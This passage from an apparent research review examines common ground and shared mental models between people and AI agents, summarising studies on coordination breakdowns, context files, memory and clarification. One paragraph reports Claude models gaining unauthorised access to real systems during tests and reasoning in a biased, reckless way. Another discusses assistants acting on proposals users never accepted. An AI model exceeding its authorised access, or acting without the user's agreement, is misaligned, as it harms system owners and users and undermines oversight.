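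The first officer's assumption fits step one of the breakdown. But the captain did ask a question, so asking doesn't always help. "Is the plane pulling to one side?" would have worked better, because the answer wouldn't have depended on what the first officer counted as trouble.

Klein and colleagues explain such failures with Herbert Clark's joint action ladder, which has four levels that a message must pass through. The table uses invented examples about a radio message telling a searcher that the drone will land by the bridge.

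| Rung | What the searcher does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Attend | Notices the message | His radio is off |
| Perceive | Takes in the words | Wind drowns out "bridge" |
| Understand | Grasps what the coordinator means | He thinks of a different bridge |
| Act | Replies, or goes to the bridge | He has stopped to help somebody |

Success at one rung usually implies success at the rungs below it, but inferring success at a higher rung is risky. If the searcher walks to the right bridge, he has almost certainly understood the message, but the coordinator takes a risk if she assumes he understood it because she sent it. If each of the four rungs succeeds 95% of the time, a message leads to the right action only about 81% of the time (0.95⁴).

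The fuel leak shows that even a downward inference can fail. The first officer replied, which is an action, so the captain had some reason to think he had been understood. But the first officer had understood a different question from the one the captain meant to ask. A short reply that fits several readings of a question is weak evidence that both people share the same reading.

### Why common ground erodes

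Klein and colleagues found six common reasons why teams lose common ground:

- They have little experience of working together.
- They have access to different data.
- The leader gives directions without a clear reason.
- They don't know about differences in one another's workload or priorities.
- They lose communication unexpectedly, or lack the skill to restore it.
- They don't check that messages have got through, and become confused about who knows what.

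Several of these can combine. On a flight from Dallas/Fort Worth to Miami, the airline's dispatcher saw thunderstorms ahead and arranged a new route with the captain and air traffic control. When the plane reached the next control centre's airspace, that centre put it back on the original route. The captain agreed, assuming the centre knew about the storms, but it had incomplete weather data and was concentrating on north–south traffic along Florida's east coast. The dispatcher, who had about 30 other planes to look after, thought the new route was settled and didn't know the centre had changed it back. The storms trapped the plane, which circled until it ran low on fuel, and the crew decided to fly through the front to reach Miami.

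Any of the three parties could have prevented this with one sentence about the weather, but each had a reason to think it was unnecessary. The dispatcher had already explained the route to the captain, and the captain thought the controllers had better information than he did.

### Keeping common ground, and what it costs

Teams use six activities to sustain common ground. Klein and colleagues don't price them separately, but each has a fairly obvious cost.

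| Activity | What the team does | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Agree on content and routines beforehand | Time spent on situations that may never arise |
| Sustain | Add clarifications and reminders | Talk that often repeats what people know |
| Update | Tell others what changed while they were away or busy | Interruptions |
| Monitor | Watch for signs that common ground is breaking down | Attention taken from one's own task |
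| Detect | Notice anomalies that suggest a mismatch | Time spent on false alarms |
| Repair | Find the mismatch and correct it | A pause in the work, and sometimes redoing it |

They list four general costs of coordination: waiting for others to finish, managing handoffs, continuing in the wrong direction until everyone has heard about a change, and working out the cause of a problem when many people are involved. Coordinating less to avoid these costs makes a breakdown more likely, but teams can also coordinate too much. For example, air traffic controllers have contributed to accidents by asking pilots for information during a checklist, after which the pilots missed critical steps.

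Klein and colleagues doubt that read-back, in which the recipient reports what they have understood, works as a general safeguard. If Veronica had told Gary that she had sent Dave the file named "Scotland", Gary might have remembered the handouts. But she would probably have given that much detail only if she had been unsure whether to send the text file, and in that case she would have asked. If she had just confirmed that she had sent the presentation, Gary would have heard the word he had used and been reassured.

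Read-back is good at catching a misheard number, because the listener repeats the wrong number. It is much worse at catching an omission or a word that two people use differently. The share of errors it catches affects whether it saves time overall. Suppose a read-back takes half a minute and a breakdown wastes an hour. If read-back caught every error, it would save time when more than one message in 120 would otherwise go wrong. If it caught only a tenth of errors, that threshold would rise to one in 12.

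Klein and colleagues think Gary should have explained his purpose, which was for Dave to run the same session in Vienna. Veronica could then have worked out what Dave needed, including things Gary forgot to mention.

### Plans that outlast their reasons

Gary and Dave could at least talk to each other. An AI agent may work from a file that somebody wrote months ago, for reasons that nobody recorded. Lindley and colleagues, at Microsoft Research, argue that stored goals and plans can persist while their meaning for the work changes. They call the ability to keep a workable basis for acting together "coordination continuity", and describe how teams maintain it as a cycle of build, act, drift and rebuild. On the hillside, it might go like this:

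- **Build:** The team agrees to search the stream last because it is in flood, and puts "stream last" in the plan.
- **Act:** The drone follows the plan and starts at the top of the slope.
- **Drift:** The water falls, and the searchers on the ground start to think of the stream as the next place to look. Nobody changes the plan.
- **Rebuild:** At the change of shift, a new coordinator asks why the stream comes last, finds that the reason no longer applies, and updates the plan.

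The stages don't always come in this order. Some drift is useful, because specialists can see a problem differently and still work together. Drift becomes harmful when their views lead to incompatible actions. To rebuild shared understanding, a team needs only enough common ground for the next step, not full agreement.

One of the three settings Lindley and colleagues drew on was a small scientific team that worked with large biological datasets and kept its slides, notes and specifications where agents could read them. Before an analysis, an agent asked the team structured questions one at a time. Three people gave three different answers to one question, which exposed a disagreement that might otherwise have stayed hidden. But much of the discussion that resolved such differences took place around the agent session and never entered the files. Colleagues who later took over the agent's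 code could see what it did but often couldn't tell why.

The second setting was a machine-learning research team, whose members rebuilt their shared understanding mainly in regular meetings. Between meetings, people who thought they had the same objective developed subtly different ideas about priorities or what counted as success. They didn't openly disagree, so they often didn't notice the differences until the next meeting. Team members said agents could make this worse by producing more code and analysis than any one person could follow.

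The third was the researchers' own shared store of files, which they call the Assembly. Its agents consulted written goals and specifications first, but the team's intentions kept changing in meetings and while people edited drafts, and the files often weren't updated to match. The Assembly also held 186 meeting transcripts, and the volume made it hard to know which material an agent was relying on.

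Checking every file before every action would take far too long. Lindley and colleagues suggest focusing on "consequential moments", when somebody is about to act on a file whose status is uncertain and a mistake would be hard to undo or would spread to others. Handovers are a clear example. Software that infers people's understanding from their actions might detect that they understand something differently, but somebody still has to judge whether the difference matters for the next step.

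The researchers say that these cases illustrate their framework and helped them develop it, but don't confirm it, and that nobody has yet tested it on new work. The studies of the other two teams had only four and seven participants, and the researchers' familiarity with the Assembly may have biased their account of it. They used AI to help analyse the interviews, which may have shaped the themes they found. All three settings involved office work with software agents, so the findings may not apply to other machines, such as robots. The interviews and records also don't directly measure anyone's mental model. Teams forgot the reasons for their decisions long before they had AI, and the researchers didn't compare these teams with similar ones that didn't use agents, so it is hard to say how much of the drift agents caused.

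### What context files change

Programmers often give coding agents a context file, which describes a project and how to work on it. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether these files help. They ran four combinations of agent and model on 300 tasks from a standard benchmark and 138 new tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written context files.

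Files that the agents generated lowered success rates by 0.5% on the standard tasks and 2% on the new ones, and raised costs by 20% and 23%, respectively. Files written by developers raised success rates by 2.4% and costs by up to 19%. None of these changes in success rate was statistically significant, but the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones.

The files led agents to run more tests, read more files and generally use the recommended tools. The agents didn't find the relevant code any faster, even though many of the files included a project overview. A person who reads such a file can therefore learn something about how the agent will approach a task, but not much about whether it will succeed. That may still be worth some extra cost for the sake of interpredictability, though the study didn't test whether people's predictions improved.

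Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, got a similar result with newer models. Claude Code passed 53% of its runs without a context file and 56% with one, while Codex passed 59% and 57%, respectively. In the runs that nearly passed, Khatri found that the agents mostly lacked skill, not information about the project. One agent, for instance, retried after a login token failed when it should have refreshed the token beforehand. However, with only 17 tasks, the study had just a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point difference.

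Neither study compared current files with outdated ones, so neither tested Lindley and colleagues' main concern. Each task was also a single job with a clear description. A file might matter more when work passes between several people and agents over months, because more of what an agent needs is missing from the code.

### When an agent remembers a proposal nobody accepted

Some agents write notes about users and consult them in later sessions, which can turn the last step of the breakdown into a lasting error. Suppose an assistant offers to decline all future sales pitches, and the user changes the subject without answering. If the assistant records only "decline sales pitches", it may treat the note as an instruction weeks later.

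Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, built 160 scenarios of this kind. In matched versions, the user either accepted the assistant's proposal or ignored it, and the same situation came up later. The assistant had to act if the user had accepted and ask if the user hadn't, and it scored a point only if it got both versions right. The best score across four models and six ways of handling memory was 0.23, slightly below the 0.25 average expected from choosing at random between acting and asking.

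Giving models more memory didn't necessarily help. When Chen and colleagues added the content of the assistant's proposals to one model's usual memory, it carried out 53% of the proposals the user had ignored, up from 26%. Recording whether the user had accepted each proposal helped much more, raising one model's score from 0.07 to 0.41, although another's stayed near zero. The researchers then added software that keeps this record and checks it before any consequential action, which improved the agents' behaviour without changing the models. They mostly tested small, fast models, so the strongest ones may do better.

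### Whether language models ask and repair

A record of what the user agreed to is useful only if somebody has established that agreement. In conversation, people establish agreement through grounding acts, such as asking what the other person meant. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, compared how often people and language models use these acts. They took conversations in which a person taught, persuaded or gave emotional support, and had a model write that person's next message from the same history. The models' messages were on average 77.5% less likely to contain a clarifying question, a follow-up question or a simple acknowledgement.

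In the emotional support conversations, human helpers asked follow-up questions in 28% of their messages, compared with 11% for GPT-3.5. The human helpers asked for clarification in 3% of messages, and GPT-3.5 never did. Shaikh and colleagues found that training models on people's preferences between answers reduced grounding acts, perhaps because people tend to prefer answers over questions. Making a model ask more questions is apparently easier than making it ask when it has misunderstood. A prompt that encouraged grounding raised follow-up questions to 42%, well above the human rate, but raised clarifications only to about 1%.

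These results are now mainly of historical interest, and they come from single messages in other people's conversations. In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), 40 people worked with GPT-4.1 on a series of puzzles. A helper could see a target pattern of four pieces, and a worker had to build it from 24 pieces, many of which looked alike. Half of the people were helpers and half were workers, with GPT-4.1 in the other role. In half of the pairs, the helper could also see the worker's progress.

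Pairs solved significantly more puzzles when the helper could see the work. In earlier experiments, pairs of people who lost this shared view talked more to make up for it. The pairs with GPT-4.1 didn't talk more, and they asked for clarification and corrected each other less than pairs with a shared view. They also didn't get more accurate over the four puzzles, although the same pieces kept coming up.

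Exchanges in the chat logs may explain this. When one person asked "is that right?", GPT-4.1 replied that it couldn't see their progress and went on to the next piece. Another person told it to rotate a piece, then had to give the same correction again in the next puzzle. People did adapt to the model, for example by using its ID numbers for the pieces.

Human workers who shared a view with the model asked fewer clarifying questions as the puzzles went on, but accuracy didn't improve. Poelitz and colleagues suspect that people asked less because the model didn't build on their questions. Between two people, fewer questions would usually mean better understanding, so anyone who counts questions to measure common ground could mistake giving up for understanding. The study had only ten people in each combination of role and view, and no human pairs for direct comparison. The researchers stress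 that the results apply only to GPT-4.1, which is well behind the models of late 2026.

Newer models can clarify a good deal when instructed to. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted 100 software projects from the freelance marketplace Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. An agent received an incomplete request, questioned a simulated client, and then built the software without further help. In a separate run, it answered questions about what the client wanted. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5% on these questions, and its software passed every test in 67 of the 100 projects. Across nine models, those that understood the requirements better also tended to deliver working software more often, though more capable models would probably do better at both anyway.

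The simulated client made clarification easier than it often is, because it was always available and a separate supervising agent checked its replies for accuracy and completeness before passing them on. The coding agent also had to finish asking questions before it started to build. In the real conversations behind the projects, about three in ten of the requirements missing from the initial request emerged after the first quarter of the exchange. An agent that asks excellent questions at the start can still miss these requirements unless it keeps checking as it works.

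An agent may also have to question what it was told at the start. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. The models were wrongly told in their instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic at first attributed the incidents largely to this false briefing, but later concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way about the evidence and pursued their tasks recklessly.

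## Experiments on shared mental models in human-machine teams

The false briefing in those tests was a mistake, but researchers can give false briefings on purpose to control what one party believes about the other and see whether the team does worse. Scheutz, DeLoach and Adams (2017), in *A Framework for Developing and Using Shared Mental Models in Human-Agent Teams*, expected teams of people and agents to benefit from shared mental models as human teams do. Few researchers have tested this by changing the models. More often, they ask people how well they and the machine understood each other, or assume the models match because of how they built the machine.

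### Giving people the wrong model

In *Shared Mental Models in Human-Agent Team Decision Making*, Walsh (2023) had 117 people plan relief for a natural disaster. In each of 12 tasks, a participant placed a resource on a map of 100 squares, using information about population, power cuts, flooding and the storm's position. A simple program helped by drawing a box around nine squares, including the one it rated best.

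Purple squares were evacuated areas, and anyone who chose one scored zero. Red squares looked valuable but were hazardous, and participants couldn't place anything there. Walsh controlled what participants knew through the instructions and checked their understanding with a quiz.

Some participants read a false statement that purple squares were densely populated and worth more than any others. Some of these participants also read that the program valued purple squares differently and wasn't always right, but they weren't told whether they or the program was mistaken. The others read that the program had the same information as they did and was 100% accurate. One version of the program took into account that people couldn't use red squares. The other didn't, and it ranked a red square highest in half of the tasks.

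| Group | Person is right about purple squares | Person knows how the program differs | Program allows for closed red squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete models | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two-way team model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Person's model of the program only | No | Yes | No |
| Program's model of the person only | No | No | Yes |
| No team model | No | No | No |

Walsh and Feigh (2023) found in *Towards Shared Mental Models in Human-AI Teams* that people who were wrong only about purple squares scored about 13 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 100, than those with complete models. People who were also wrong about the program scored about 22 points lower. People who worked with the better-informed program scored 5 points higher than those who worked with the other version, but this difference was not statistically significant. Those with the other version did take 8 seconds longer on each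 task and looked up information five more times.

In this experiment, the person's model of the machine mainly affected how good the decisions were, while the machine's model of the person mainly affected how much work the decisions took. People who understood the program could make up for its lack of information about red squares by spending more time and effort. People who misunderstood a program that had this information checked less than the other groups, presumably because they saw no reason to, and scored significantly worse than those with a two-way model.

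This is good evidence that knowing about a partner helps, but the information people received about the program also gave them a hint about the task. Someone who reads that the program values purple squares differently may realize that her own valuation could be wrong. Walsh found that people with this hint caught up considerably over the 12 tasks, so they may have used it to correct their beliefs about the task. The program's "model" of the person contained only which squares she could use.

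The experiment also varied accuracy more than similarity. The person and the program didn't hold the same false belief about purple squares in any group, so the results can't show whether agreeing on something false would have helped or hurt.

An earlier experiment in the dissertation tested whether a decision aid helps people more when it matches how they make decisions. Walsh classified people by their decision-making style, then invited them back to work with an aid. One aid reduced the kinds of information they had to consider from six to three, to suit people who use shortcuts. The other reduced the number of locations from 100 to 50, to suit people who weigh everything. Both improved accuracy, but Walsh found no significant benefit from giving people the aid that matched their own style. The first aid was faster for everyone. That aid may have been easier to use, or the two styles may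 not have differed enough for matching to matter.

### Two machines that agree

A person advised by one agent can compare its advice only with her own judgment. In *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams* (2025), Narayanan and Feigh studied 80 people who each managed two agents. One agent recommended where to put food, and the other where to put a generator. Both used information about flooding and no-go areas, which each agent showed the manager only as a single combined map.

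The agents combined the information in the same way for half of the managers and in different ways for the rest, so the agents' maps could conflict in the second condition. Half of the managers in each condition received an explanation of how the agents worked together.

Managers with the explanation decided faster, checked less information and accepted the agents' suggestions more often, but they were no better at accepting the right suggestions and rejecting the wrong ones. Each agent was right only half the time, so accepting more of its advice was not in itself an improvement. When the agents' maps conflicted, managers without the explanation made better decisions on average. Narayanan and Feigh think the conflict made the managers without the explanation vigilant, while those with it began with an "illusion of understanding".

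They also report that when the maps conflicted, only the managers with the explanation improved significantly over the 12 tasks. These managers gained about 1.03 points per task and the others 0.57, each with a standard error of about 0.4. But the difference of 0.46 has a standard error of nearly 0.6, so it could easily be due to chance.

Similarity and accuracy need separate scores because two agents can agree and both be wrong. In six of the 12 tasks, the agents that agreed with each other produced the same wrong map, and the manager had no correct one to compare it with. When the agents disagreed, only one map was wrong at a time, and the conflict between the maps was a sign of a mistake. Designers who make two agents more consistent could therefore remove the only sign that one of them is wrong.

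The two experiments seem to conflict, since an accurate model of the machine raised scores in Walsh's but not in this one. Perhaps Walsh's participants had few other ways to notice a problem, whereas these managers could see two maps that didn't match. If so, telling people about a machine would help most when its behaviour doesn't already reveal the problem. The researchers warn that 12 tasks may also be too few to show the long-term benefits.

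### Measuring the match

Researchers know what mental model they teach participants through instructions, but people usually form their own. In *Let's Think Together!*, Schelble, Flathmann and colleagues (2022) assessed shared mental models, performance and trust in human-agent teams. A related study, *I See You*, varied how much location information teammates could see and measured how similar their mental models were. Its teams played NeoCITIES, a game in which players send police cars, fire engines and other resources to emergencies in a fictional city.

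Teams with agents outperformed human-only teams, and teams with more than one agent did best. With good spatial information, mental models tended to be more similar in teams with agents and less similar in human-only teams. This difference between the two kinds of team was statistically significant, but the effect within each kind was inconclusive. Players said the information helped them start forming a shared understanding and made the agent easier to understand.

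The finding is a reason not to assume that a common display always produces a shared model. It doesn't show that similarity made any team perform better, because the agents may just have been good at the game. *AI-teaming*, a 2024 review of the field by Schmutz, Outland and colleagues, found no study that had quantitatively linked shared mental models to performance in human-AI teams. Walsh's experiment comes close because it links people's knowledge to their scores, but it set that knowledge through instructions and did not compute how closely two models matched.

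### Feeling understood and performing well

Asking people whether they share an understanding with a machine is much easier than measuring that understanding, but their answers can be misleading. In *Who/What is My Teammate?* (McNeese, Schelble and colleagues, 2021), 60 people played NeoCITIES in teams of three. Ten teams had three people, ten had two people and one agent, ten had one person and two agents, and ten had only agents. Each team played five five-minute rounds, and the people then rated their team's shared knowledge, environment and interaction.

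Human-only teams gave themselves an average of 75 out of 100, and the mixed teams about 43. (The abstract describes this as 58% lower, but it is about 42% lower.) Yet the mixed teams scored significantly higher in the game, and agent-only teams scored highest. The mixed teams also did better on what the researchers call team situation awareness, a measure of whether the right resources reached an emergency in the right order and close together. This suggests that the mixed teams coordinated better than the human-only teams, even though they felt they understood each other less.

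The agents had trained on 200,000 simulated rounds, while the people had read a page of instructions and watched some short videos. Replacing a beginner with an expert often raises a team's score even if the expert is hard to work with. The agents also couldn't send messages, so they were unlikely to score well on the survey statement that teammates "consistently demonstrate effective listening skills".

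Across all the teams with people in them, higher ratings went with lower scores, but this does not mean that feeling understood made anyone play worse. Suppose three human-only teams rate themselves 70, 75 and 80 and score 50, 52 and 54, while three mixed human-agent teams rate themselves 40, 45 and 50 and score 70, 72 and 74. Higher ratings go with higher scores within each kind of team, but the correlation across all six is −0.91 because the mixed teams have lower ratings and higher scores. Researchers have to compare mixed teams with each other to find out whether shared understanding helps them.

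In *The impact of multimodal communication on a shared mental model*, Hanna and Richards (2018) found that people in human-machine teams who reported more shared understanding also reported more trust and better performance. Each participant worked with Charlie, a virtual scientist, to trap an animal by fencing off eight regions around it. The two took turns choosing a region and could discuss their choices using a menu of messages. In one study, 66 university students completed the task, and in the other, 20 pupils aged 13 and 14 took part.

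Participants rated their agreement with statements such as "Charlie and I worked well together". Their ratings of shared task understanding correlated at 0.83 with trust. Trust correlated at 0.97 with commitment, meaning whether people did what they had promised Charlie, and commitment correlated at 0.94 with performance.

Correlations this high suggest that the questions measured much the same thing. A player who enjoyed the game could have rated everything highly. The published regressions also appear to rest on only 16 people. Hanna and Richards also recorded what players did, and found that each round took a smaller share of the total time than the one before. But players could choose any region in the first round and had only two open regions in each later one, so they would probably have got faster anyway.

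People kept about 38% of their promises to Charlie in the first round and 71% in the last. A machine that predicted its partner's actions from what she agreed to do would have made many mistakes at the start. Its predictions would have improved even if it had learned nothing, because she had become more reliable.

### The synthetic pilot

Unlike Charlie's partners, who could wait for each message, a pilot's crewmates often need information before they have time to ask for it. Mustafa Demir, Nathan McNeese, Nancy Cooke and colleagues studied this in three-member crews operating a simulated uncrewed aircraft, some with a machine as the pilot. According to Schmutz and colleagues' summary of one of these studies, crews with a machine coordinated and performed worse than all-human crews, including novice ones.

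Another study counted how often crew members volunteered information and how often they asked for it. Crews that included a machine did less of both and performed worse. Because people also volunteered less, the drop in requests seems more likely to reflect a breakdown in communication than teammates anticipating each other's needs. An anticipation ratio could hide a drop in both, as Hoeft warned.

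These results fit the idea that people find it hard to anticipate a machine's needs, but people may also know what information the machine needs and not send it because they doubt it will understand a message they haven't phrased correctly. McNeese and colleagues point out that the AI teammates of the time couldn't use language reliably and missed much of the context, and that earlier work had found their coordination rigid. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could pause the task and ask crew members what the pilot needs next. If they know but don't send it, the problem is in communication rather than in their model of the pilot.

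Practice can remove some of the problem. Schmutz and colleagues describe a study by Johnson and colleagues in which coordination training improved the performance of mixed teams working under degraded conditions, especially the weaker teams.

### Why adding a machine can make coordination worse

The evidence is more mixed than Schmutz and colleagues suggest in their review, where they conclude that adding an AI teammate often reduces coordination, communication and trust. They report that the mixed teams in McNeese and colleagues' NeoCITIES experiment performed worst, when the human-only teams did. The results from crews with a synthetic pilot support their conclusion, but the NeoCITIES results are a counterexample, at least for performance and the timing of the team's actions.

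The losses that researchers do find probably arise partly because teammates predict each other less well, but two of the studies in the review suggest other causes.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues replaced one member of a team with an AI agent in a video game. Coordination failures rose and performance fell, which the review attributes to people making less effort. The effect was largest in teams of low and medium skill. People can leave work to a teammate even when they can predict its behavior accurately.

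Musick and colleagues interviewed people who had worked with a human teammate they believed was an AI. The participants described communication as difficult and thought the AI had got in the way of a shared understanding. Believing that a partner is a machine can therefore be enough to make people feel they understand it less. The belief may also change their behaviour. If they stop explaining themselves, for example, their partner will find them harder to predict.

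A fall in trust can make a person's model of a machine more accurate. Schmutz and colleagues report that people tend to overestimate an AI system at first and then trust it less. Suppose a searcher expects her drone to be right 95% of the time, but it is right only 80% of the time. If her trust falls to 80%, her model of the drone has improved. The fall does harm only if she goes on to trust the drone less than its accuracy warrants, or distrusts it in cases where it is reliable. In a chess study, where the AI was known to be far stronger than people, participants trusted its suggestions more than a human's.

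Language models remove some of these obstacles because they can hold an ordinary conversation, which neither the NeoCITIES agents nor other AI teammates of 2021 could do reliably. Schmutz and colleagues thought that GPT-4o, released in 2024, showed that AI was ready to be a teammate. But Poelitz and colleagues' puzzle experiment with GPT-4.1, a model now out of date, suggests that fluent language doesn't guarantee that partners build on what they have said.

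Better models would not necessarily fix the other two problems. People might make even less effort when working with a more capable machine, and those who expect a machine to misunderstand them may still say less to it. An experiment could separate the effects of people's beliefs about their partner from the effects of what the partner does. It would pair some participants with a person and others with an AI, then tell half of each group that their partner is a person and the other half that it is an AI.

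### Whether machines can be teammates

Some researchers think the word "teammate" is part of the problem. In 2007, Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass questioned whether robots could be teammates. One objection is that a machine has no commitments. It can follow a plan, but it owes no one anything and gives up nothing by staying with the job. Ben Shneiderman, who prefers to call machines tools, makes the more practical objection that designers who imitate a human colleague may neglect what machines do better than people.

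Charles Billings and David Woods, who both studied cockpit automation, stressed a lasting asymmetry between people and machines. People can often notice that a partner is confused and adapt, while machines are much less able to do this, so most of the coordination falls on people. A designer who assumes the two are equal teammates may assign half of the coordination to the machine, leaving that half undone. People are also likely to keep the responsibility. Narayanan and Feigh expect them to stay at the top of the hierarchy in safety-critical decisions for legal and ethical reasons, whatever the machines can do.

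Those who defend calling humans and machines a "team" start from interdependence. The National Academies cite a definition of a team as two or more individuals with common goals, assigned roles and interdependence, none of which obviously requires a person. If a searcher's next move depends on the drone's, and the drone's depends on hers, each has to predict the other, whether or not the drone can make a promise. In *Designing Human-Agent Collaborations*, Cila (2022) takes the ideas of commitment, responsiveness and support from the philosophy of shared activity and treats them as subjects for design.

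Commitment matters for prediction when something happens that nobody planned for. If a drone always signals before it leaves, the searcher can rely on the signal as much as on a colleague's promise, and perhaps more. But if Alice has promised to lead Bob home and finds the road closed, her promise gives her a reason to tell him, even though neither of them had thought of closed roads. A rule about signalling before departure doesn't cover a closed road.

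Walsh's experiment gives the defenders some support, but it doesn't settle what to call the machine. The program was a simple calculation that drew a box on a map. Few people would call it a teammate, but people worked longer and harder when it didn't allow for what they could do. The machine seems to need to take account of the person because of how their work fits together, whatever designers call it.

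The critics are right about many of the experiments, though. Schmutz and colleagues say that many of the AI "team members" are better viewed as tools, so researchers may not be studying teaming at all. Narayanan and Feigh similarly point out that most experiments have given the person and the AI much the same role and information, whereas the definition they use requires team members to have different roles and rely on each other. Results from such experiments may not apply to pairs that can't do each other's jobs, such as a surgeon and a robot or a searcher and a drone.

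### What the designs leave uncertain

Many of the experiments are too small to detect the modest effects seen in human teams. Suppose the correlation between similar models and performance is 0.33 in mixed teams, as it was in DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus's pooled results. At the usual 5% significance threshold, a study of ten teams has about a 15% chance of detecting it, and a study of 30 teams has about a 43% chance. Researchers would need about 70 teams for an 80% chance. A small study that finds no link is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

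Having a person play the part of the machine, as in Musick and colleagues' study, creates a different problem. The method is useful for studying what people expect of an AI, but the hidden human has human common sense and makes human mistakes. Participants may find such a partner easier to predict than a real system, or be puzzled when a supposed machine behaves like a person. Researchers can infer little from either reaction about how people would learn a real system's error boundary.

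The tasks are also short. The NeoCITIES players had 25 minutes together, and their scores did not change significantly between rounds, so the experiment provides little evidence about how understanding develops. Narayanan and Feigh designed their experiment to fit within an hour and don't know whether the differences would last. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 133 empirical studies and found that researchers had paid far less attention to how teams form and improve over the long term than to roles and coordination. In an hour, people have little chance to learn a machine's rare failures and can't see how an update makes their knowledge out of date.

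The experiments also cover a narrow range of settings. *Human-Agent Team Dynamics*, a review of 101 articles published from 2004 to 2021, found that more than half of the empirical studies concerned the military and defence. Much of the other evidence comes from online games. Crowd workers placing imaginary generators don't face a disaster planner's risks, and they lack the experience that would help them notice bad advice.

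Finally, researchers have no agreed way to measure the machine's side of a shared mental model. In *Influence of Human-AI Team Structuring on Shared Mental Models*, Narayanan and Feigh note that the methods and the aspects they cover vary with the team's goals and setting. Walsh's program had one fact about its user, the NeoCITIES agents had a map of the city and its emergencies, and Hanna and Richards relied on people's ratings of what they shared with Charlie. These studies' results about "shared mental models" may therefore have little to do with each other.

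With language models, researchers can ask both partners the same questions, as Jonker and colleagues' definition requires. But a machine's answer reveals its working model of a teammate only if the machine also acts on that answer. For example, an agent might correctly report that a searcher is too busy for minor alerts, then send her another minor alert.
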